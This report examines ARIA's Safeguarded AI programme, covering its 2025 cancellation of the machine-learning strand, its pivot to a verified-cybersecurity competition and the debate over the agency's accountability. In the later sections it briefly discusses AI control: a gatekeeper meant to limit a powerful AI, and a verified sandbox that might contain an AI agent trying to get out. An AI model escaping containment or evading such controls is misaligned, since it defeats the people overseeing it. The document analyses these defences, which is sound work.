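Outside experts are better at checking facts than at judging whether an unusual idea is promising. The National Academies cite a randomised study in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. DARPA avoids peer review for this reason. ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but lets its directors overrule them, and about half of its projects would not have been funded if it had chosen the highest-scoring proposals. The National Academies committee found no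 sign that these projects had done worse, though too few projects had been completed for a firm conclusion. In provable safety, outsiders could therefore check whether a certificate is valid and covers the right network, but they should have less influence over whether the theory behind it deserves another year.

Red teams have the strongest record in this field because of HACMS, where attackers found faults that the proofs did not cover. They would be valuable for Safeguarded AI's software, especially if they also looked for omissions in the specifications. They could not have judged the programme's theory in 2024, when there was no software to attack.

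A separate reviewer is most useful when no written criterion covers the case and a whole strand is at stake. At ARIA, Deputy CEO Pippy James already oversees the research portfolio and could take such decisions after written advice from the Programme Director and an outside expert. The reviewer should not control where the released money goes, since someone who wants it for another programme also has a conflict of interest. A new Programme Director can also bring fresh judgement, but less so if they helped run the programme from the start, as Ammann did.

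Publishing criteria takes less effort than the other remedies and makes them work better. Without published criteria, an evaluator has to decide both what counts as success and whether a team has achieved it, and the Programme Director can always reply that the evaluator chose the wrong test. Individual projects need less protection, so a Programme Director can usually close one after a quarterly review, as long as the records explain why.

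### The dispute over accountability

Some critics want people outside ARIA to examine how it makes such decisions. George Freeman, a former science minister who supported its creation, told Grove in February 2026 that ARIA should be accountable to ministers and Parliament for its strategy, criteria and performance. Its founding law lets it avoid ministerial review for its first ten years. Freeman wants ARIA's chair and board to explain their strategy to the House of Commons committees on science and public accounts, but he does not want ministers to control its research or make it fill in Treasury forms every six months. He also worries that ARIA spreads its money over very different fields and, unlike DARPA, has no defence procurement budget behind it.

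Terence Kealey goes further, objecting that the government set up ARIA without trying to model its costs and benefits and accepted DARPA's reputation without examining it. Kealey says DARPA has refused to be audited, and asks whether technology advanced any faster because of it. For example, Arpanet depended on packet switching, a way of sending data in small blocks, which Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had developed independently. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues know of one pair of historians who gained access to DARPA's archives, which is very little scrutiny in about 60 years for an agency that spends some $3bn a year.

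ARIA's case for independence rests on the kind of research it funds. The law allows ARIA to give particular weight to the large potential benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure, and the agency expects its impact to take about a decade. A minister who needed good news before an election might cancel a project two years before it produced anything. Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, argued that a single breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the investment. He may be right, but ARIA could use the same argument to excuse bad decisions until the breakthrough arrived.

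ARIA also rejects the idea that it is unaccountable, pointing out that it answers to Parliament and its select committees, that the National Audit Office can scrutinise it, and that it publishes annual accounts. It told Grove that it is the most transparent UK research funder, because it publishes its calls for proposals and summaries of every project. The government's chief scientific adviser sits on its board, and a senior civil servant attended three of the four board meetings in 2025–26 as an observer.

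ARIA discloses much less about why it continues or stops a project than about what it funds and how much it spends. According to the standard ARIA grant letter, the agency is subject to the UK's information laws except the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use that Act to demand its reviews. The letter also treats the teams' progress reports as confidential. Some of this secrecy is justified, because researchers will be less honest about failures if competitors can read about them. But the secrecy also makes it hard for Freeman's committee, or anyone else, to tell whether ARIA stops projects on good evidence.

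The available audit findings do not show whether ARIA stops the right projects. Forvis Mazars, ARIA's internal auditor, examined its core controls for monitoring programmes in 2025–26. It gave them "substantial" assurance, the highest of four ratings, and asked for one low-priority improvement. ARIA also reports a clean opinion from its external auditor. These are good results for an agency only three years into its work, but a funder that held every review on time and regularly stopped the wrong projects could receive the same ratings.

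Freeman's demand is reasonable and would not require ministers to approve individual grants. ARIA could tell Parliament each year how many projects it had rated red, redirected and closed, how much money this had released, and which written criteria had reached their deadlines. Presenting these figures beside the high rate of major changes that ARIA already tells teams to expect would make it harder for critics to portray every closure as waste. Kealey's question, whether an agency speeds up technology, is harder to answer in most fields. Safeguarded AI is an exception, because anyone can run a general model on the programme's tasks and estimate the lead time.

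Annual totals would still not show whether individual decisions were sound. To judge that, outside researchers would need the milestones, ratings and reasons behind each decision. ARPA-E released anonymised project records to Goldstein and Kearney when the agency was about six years old. ARIA could make a similar arrangement now, while it can still decide what its staff should record.

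## How Safeguarded AI was redirected in 2025 and 2026

ARIA stopped the competition to run Safeguarded AI's machine-learning strand shortly before proposals were due on 1 October 2025. By May 2026 it had also dropped the second phase of applications, changed the Programme Director and published a thesis with a different goal. ARIA was reacting to events outside the programme, for which it had set no gate, and no project had failed.

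### The decision to stop

ARIA published its account of the decision on 28 November 2025, in an interview with David Dalrymple. Dalrymple had come to think that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, because general AI models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18m organisation was supposed to develop, but had not realised that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. Dalrymple mentioned the poor odds in a conversation with ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's Technical Specialist. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, the chief executive, when they called him.

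Dalrymple does not date the conversation or the notice to applicants. The decision came shortly before 1 October and was public by 28 November, so applicants learned of it sometime in those eight weeks or so. The exact date matters for judging how ARIA treated them. A team that heard in September could have saved some of the work on a proposal of up to 50 pages, while one that heard in November, when ARIA had planned to hold interviews, would already have finished the proposal and persuaded other funders to promise at least £3.6m.

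ARIA had paid up to five teams to prepare their proposals. Other applicants were working at their own expense.

### From machine learning to cybersecurity

In November Dalrymple could describe the replacement only in outline. The tooling would broaden from a focus on checking controllers for physical systems to also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once relied on dedicated wires, but some connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

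ARIA next redirected the applications strand towards cybersecurity, cancelling the planned second-phase call for physical systems in an early 2026 statement on Ammann's programme page. The first-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. The first phase had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The team led by HASH had interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of their work, and begun working with industrial partners. Under the old plan, it could have competed for full-time funding to turn those models into a product.

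Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann took over as Programme Director. ARIA left the tooling teams' contracts, funding and objectives unchanged.

In a thesis published in May 2026, Ammann confirmed that the £18m had gone to tooling and set out a much larger ambition for it. Existing proof software was designed for people, but Ammann wants a database that many AI agents can use at once, each working on its own copy and merging its changes later. An agent could add a theorem only after the database had checked the proof. ARIA already supports related work on Automerge, which merges changes that people make to separate copies of the same data. Kleppmann (2026) mentions in *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)* that Safeguarded AI had funded this work for the past year. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the plan to Edgar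 Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of most business databases. Codd's idea took many years to reach ordinary companies, and Safeguarded AI has only until the end of 2027.

ARIA's published budget figures are not fully consistent. At the start of December 2025, ARIA had planned but not yet awarded about £27m. The £18m for tooling and a new £20m for cybersecurity total £38m, yet ARIA still puts the whole programme's funding at £59m. Earlier awards may have cost less than planned, or the two sums may overlap, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the cybersecurity work displaced.

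### The cybersecurity call

ARIA opened the £20m competition on 20 May 2026 to find out whether AI can make formal verification practical for cyber defence. In the call for proposals, Ammann planned to give three to six Blue Teams about £2.5m to £3.5m each to build security software and prove its most important properties. One Red Team would get £2m to £3m to try to break that software, and no organisation could do both jobs.

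One of the suggested targets is software that controls who can join a private network. Many organisations connect laptops and servers through WireGuard, which encrypts the traffic between them. Separate software distributes the keys and sets which devices each one may contact. If this software fails to withdraw access when an employee leaves, someone with the old laptop may still be able to connect. A Blue Team would specify that only authorised devices can discover or reach one another, then prove that this stays true whenever an administrator adds a device, replaces a key or withdraws access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the organisation has identified its users correctly.

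This specification is far easier to write than one for a national grid, because the organisation has already chosen the rules and the model needs no physics. Ammann also asks teams for a first target that is useful on its own, followed by harder ones, which resembles the progression of problem sizes in the original thesis.

Teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and prove for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for a week, and in the last week each team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. The first start date is 1 September 2026 and the work ends in November 2027, which leaves time for about seven cycles. Ammann expects a team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.4m over seven cycles, which is roughly half of a typical award.

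ARIA will get feedback much sooner this way than from a 12-month review. But a week is short for attackers who may have to test five systems at once, and the HACMS red team had six weeks. The new Red Team can at least watch the software being built, and AI may speed up its work. ARIA could strengthen the test by having the Red Team keep attacking earlier systems after their builders have moved on. Otherwise a system might face only one week of attack.

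Ammann lists nine considerations for judging a project, including the precision of the specification and the results of the attacks, but sets no minimum for any of them. The closest thing to a kill criterion in the terms is a rule on adoption. If a team has taken no steps to commercialise or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly. The rule sets out what to check, when to check it, what action may follow and who decides. But "steps" is a loose threshold, and ARIA will already have spent the money by the time the rule applies.

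The first round closed on 1 July, and ARIA was due to tell applicants the results by 31 July. It has not yet named the winners. On the programme's funding page, Ammann promises an announcement "in the coming months" and invites more Blue Teams to apply. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, gives a later deadline of 31 October 2026. ARIA had expected to assess late applications about once a month but now does so every quarter. If the first teams started on time, the Red Team made its first attacks in mid-October, and the first larger review is due around February 2027.

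### Three reasons and what each one undermines

ARIA gave its three reasons one at a time. In the November interview, it cited rapid progress in general AI. In the statement on applications, it said this progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. In the May thesis, Ammann added that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA had already cancelled the machine-learning award when it published the last two reasons. Each of the three weakens a different part of the original plan.

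| Reason | What it undermines | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| General AI will gain the planned abilities by default | Paying a dedicated team £18m to develop them | The gatekeeper, and the need for world models, specifications and proof checkers |
| Dangerous AI will be openly available | Confining such AI to verified systems, and keeping the machine-learning methods secret | The value of a certified controller to a grid or hospital |
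| International agreement is unlikely to come in time | Persuading rival developers to choose the safe path together | Any tool that one organisation can use alone |

Dalrymple's evidence for the first reason was that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations, both in use and in METR's measurements. This was indirect evidence about verification, because METR's tasks do not require proofs. General models have since become much better at proofs, so the forecast looks right for that part of the work. It is less clearly right for the rest, because the machine-learning organisation was also supposed to train controllers with proved bounds, and the benchmarks of verified code do not test that. Dalrymple expected "many" of the planned capabilities to arrive by default, but ARIA cancelled the work on all of them.

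The second reason is harder to check because ARIA did not name an openly available model or a test that one had passed. It concluded directly from the speed of AI progress that the premise had failed. That may well be correct, but developers can make models more capable without publishing the weights. A result from the AI Security Institute on a specific open model would have been much better evidence.

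If the premise has failed, secrecy protects much less than it did, and ARIA's attitude to AI companies has changed accordingly. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to keep the outputs of the machine-learning work from spreading, but by November 2025 hoped that frontier companies would train their next models on ARIA's open-source tools and examples. A proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof, unlike a test, has to cover every case. Helping the companies makes sense if capable models are coming anyway; otherwise ARIA would be accelerating progress that it had once planned to keep secret.

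Losing the prospect of agreement damages the original argument most. In Dalrymple's strategic model, a certified grid controller mattered to the safety of superhuman AI because it would help persuade rival developers to accept the same discipline. Without an agreement, the controller is still useful to the grid but no longer serves that purpose. The plan was already fragile, since under the original figures a developer had to be about 87% sure that a rival would cooperate. Ammann cites no particular event or failed negotiation, so a government that wanted to revive the idea would not know what ARIA would count as progress.

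### A different goal

The gatekeeper was meant to limit what a powerful AI system could do. The new programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break into. If a company gave an AI system control of a power grid, a verified firewall could prevent outsiders from taking over the controls. It would not stop the AI system itself from shutting down the wrong power station, which is the kind of failure the original programme was trying to prevent.

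The goals do overlap. The cybersecurity call covers the software that AI models run on, where proofs could help protect a model's weights from theft or stop one customer's data from reaching another. It also covers sandboxes and other barriers between programs. A verified sandbox might contain an AI agent that was trying to get out, but the verification would not show whether the actions allowed inside were safe.

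Ammann's thesis also depends more openly on AI systems behaving well. Proof checking removes the need to trust an AI system blindly, but Ammann writes that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The thesis leaves open whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". Dalrymple's original plan was meant to provide safety even if they did not. ARIA will monitor the question but has set no result that would make it change course again.

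There is a good case for the new goal on its own terms. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, argues that bug-finding AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also install each fix on old systems that they can't easily switch off. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before anyone has to patch them. Ammann reports that AI models have found a fault in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed since 2003, and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. If searches like these become easy to run, it would make little sense to wait for a perfect gatekeeper while hospitals run vulnerable software.

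The same essay describes how engineers had a general AI model rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This is an impressive result for a model with no special training in proofs. But the theorem covers only files that the program itself compressed, not the corrupt files an attacker would send. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard.

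ARIA's estimate of the benefit is less convincing. In the call, Ammann puts the cost of cyberattacks at several trillion pounds a year and attributes 30–40% to attacks that use only code and a connection. On that basis, a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. But the other 60–70% comes from methods such as phishing and tampering with suppliers, and attackers stopped by verified software could switch to those. A handful of components will also provide only a small part of the value of a complete defence. Even so, preventing one large attack on a hospital system might be enough to justify the programme's £20m.

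The 2026 thesis still lists grids, supply chains and clinical trials as areas for later work. Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications competition in 2027. If one opened that January and took as long as the cybersecurity call to choose teams and start work, the teams would have about eight months before the programme ended, which makes the change closer to a cancellation than a postponement for physical systems.

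### What became of the milestones

ARIA met most of the early milestones in its 2025 calendar. The cancellation then removed or altered most of what followed.

| Milestone in the 2025 plans | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| First-phase machine-learning teams prepare proposals | Met: ARIA reports funding up to five |
| Machine-learning proposals arrive by 1 October 2025, with a decision in December | Dropped |
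| First-phase applications projects finish by March 2026 | Kept: ARIA let all of them run to their scheduled end |
| The machine-learning organisation starts work in early 2026 and approves the software requirements in May | Dropped, with no replacement announced for the approval |
| ARIA decides around June 2026 whether backend and interface teams continue | Result not announced |
| ARIA chooses two to four application areas in July 2026 | Replaced by the choice of cybersecurity teams |
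| Theory teams hand over the languages in September 2026 | Handover not announced |
| The machine-learning organisation takes over the finished software in 2027 | Dropped, and long-term maintenance is an open question |
| Application teams deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027 | Changed to verified security software by November 2027 |

The June 2026 decision on the £14.2m of backend and interface work should have been one of the programme's most informative gates. In May, shortly before the review was due, Ammann described tooling as fully funded. That does not rule out a serious review, because ARIA could still have ended an award. But a funder that has just moved £18m into an area is under some pressure to find that it is going well. ARIA could help to address doubts about the review by publishing how many teams passed and how many had to change their plans.

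The theory handover is also unconfirmed. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least 11 of the 22 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, including the one on the core representation. A closed project may have finished successfully, and an active one may be extending work it has already delivered. In the May thesis, Ammann still planned a reference definition of the languages but gave no date for it. So the deadline may have passed without a result, or ARIA may have replaced it without announcing it when the plan changed.

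A delay would do less harm now than under the original schedule, because the Blue Teams no longer have to wait for the theorists. Ammann invites them to use whatever AI and tools they can find, so they can prove their software in existing languages while the theoretical work continues. The cybersecurity work could therefore succeed without anyone using ARIA's toolkit, so a reviewer in 2027 should ask how many Blue Teams chose the toolkit over the alternatives, and why.

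### Judging the decision

One argument for the decision is that it was quick and saved money ARIA had not yet committed. If ARIA had made the award in December and reached the same conclusion a year later, it would have had to wind down a new non-profit after spending perhaps £9m. Another is that general AI had reduced the value such an organisation could add. Suppose the organisation's work had seemed worth £300m in 2024, but all except £30m of that value would now arrive without it. Spending £18m would then be worthwhile only if the team had at least a 60% chance of success, compared with 6% before.

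Dalrymple also deserves credit for closing a strand that Dalrymple had designed. People who start a project are expected to find that difficult, but this decision seems to have taken one conversation and one call. It helped that the £18m stayed in the programme. Dalrymple and Ammann could spend it on tooling, which they also believed in, so neither had to argue that ARIA should fund somebody else's ideas. ARIA has not published a comparison of the expanded tooling work with what its other programmes could have done with the money.

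The first argument against the decision is its timing. The decision depended on how fast general AI would progress. ARIA had asked applicants for baselines and forecasts of that progress, which would have given it several estimates, but it cancelled the competition before reading them. Applicants had an interest in forecasting slow progress, but their baseline measurements would still have been useful.

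A rough calculation suggests that the proposals might have been worth reading. Suppose Dalrymple thought there was a 60% chance that ARIA would choose nobody, and so a 40% chance that it would choose one of the proposals. If ten applicants each had three people working for another three weeks, at £2,000 per person per week, finishing the proposals would have cost £180,000. Leaving aside ARIA's own time, that cost would have been justified if a winning team could be expected to produce at least £450,000 more value (2.5% of the award) than spending the same £18m on tooling. Waiting until December would probably have caused little delay, since ARIA was still working out the replacement plan in November.

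Applicants would have paid most of the £180,000 to take part in a competition that ARIA expected nobody to win. ARIA could have avoided this by telling them at once that the odds had fallen and asking for two pages instead of 50. Each team could have sent its baseline measurements and explained what it would achieve that a general model would not. If none had a good answer, ARIA would have had a much stronger reason to stop.

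A written criterion would have helped both the applicants and ARIA. When ARIA opened the competition in June 2025, it could have announced that it would try general models on a sample of the planned tasks in August and cancel the award if they did well enough. Applicants would then have known the risk before they started writing their applications. Dalrymple, the Programme Director, would not have needed a colleague to point out that ARIA could stop the competition. ARIA had that power all along, but Dalrymple was treating the competition as something that had to run its course.

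The cancellation of the second applications phase is harder to defend. If general AI was going to supply the abilities of the machine-learning organisation, the application teams could have used general models instead, so the first reason for the redirection made their work more practical. The spread of dangerous AI also did not make a certified grid controller less useful to a grid operator. ARIA's real reasons were probably speed and focus. Dalrymple argued that AI would change society sooner than expected and that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical industries. Those are sensible reasons to put cybersecurity first, but they don't explain why ARIA could not keep two physical projects going at a modest cost.

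With both strands gone, nobody in the programme is responsible for testing whether an AI controller with proved bounds can outperform one without them. Sceptics claimed it could not, and the machine-learning strand was meant to refute them. Even with general AI, somebody still has to take one of the nine teams' test problems, have a general model build and certify a controller, and compare it with an ordinary one. A few people could do this for perhaps £1m, about a twentieth of the cybersecurity budget, and it would continue to provide some evidence on the programme's original question.

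Applicants' views would help in judging the decision, but ARIA has not named the machine-learning teams it paid, and rejected or cancelled applicants may be reluctant to criticise a funder whose money they may want in future. The public comments come from people with a stake in the result. Dei Vilkinsons's recollection that fine-tuning had once seemed a prerequisite for the toolkit supports the decision, but his company, HASH, both gained and lost from it. HASH leads part of the expanded tooling work, but its supply-chain project lost the chance to compete for a second phase.

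Outside support for the new direction also needs to be interpreted carefully. In the cybersecurity call, Ammann cites several opinions, including a 2025 prediction by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream. Kleppmann has since announced a research centre with £2.4m from another ARIA programme. He made the prediction well before the announcement, so the grant is no reason to dismiss it. But the prediction is about the future of verification, and someone could accept it and still think that ARIA should have read the proposals.

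### An earlier change of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, changed course because its own research had gone slowly. In a December 2020 strategy update, it reported limited progress on the lines of research it had started in 2017, and its leaders began looking for more promising ones. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this work had largely failed, but he was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a mistaken theory.

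ARIA can learn less from its cancelled machine-learning award than MIRI could from its own research, because nobody had attempted ARIA's work before the award was cancelled. But MIRI had kept much of its research private, so outsiders could not judge whether its attempt had been a fair one. MIRI was also unsure whether the theory was wrong or the execution was poor, which makes it harder for other funders to decide whether a different team should try again. Two independent teams working on the same problem would have made it easier to tell which was the cause.
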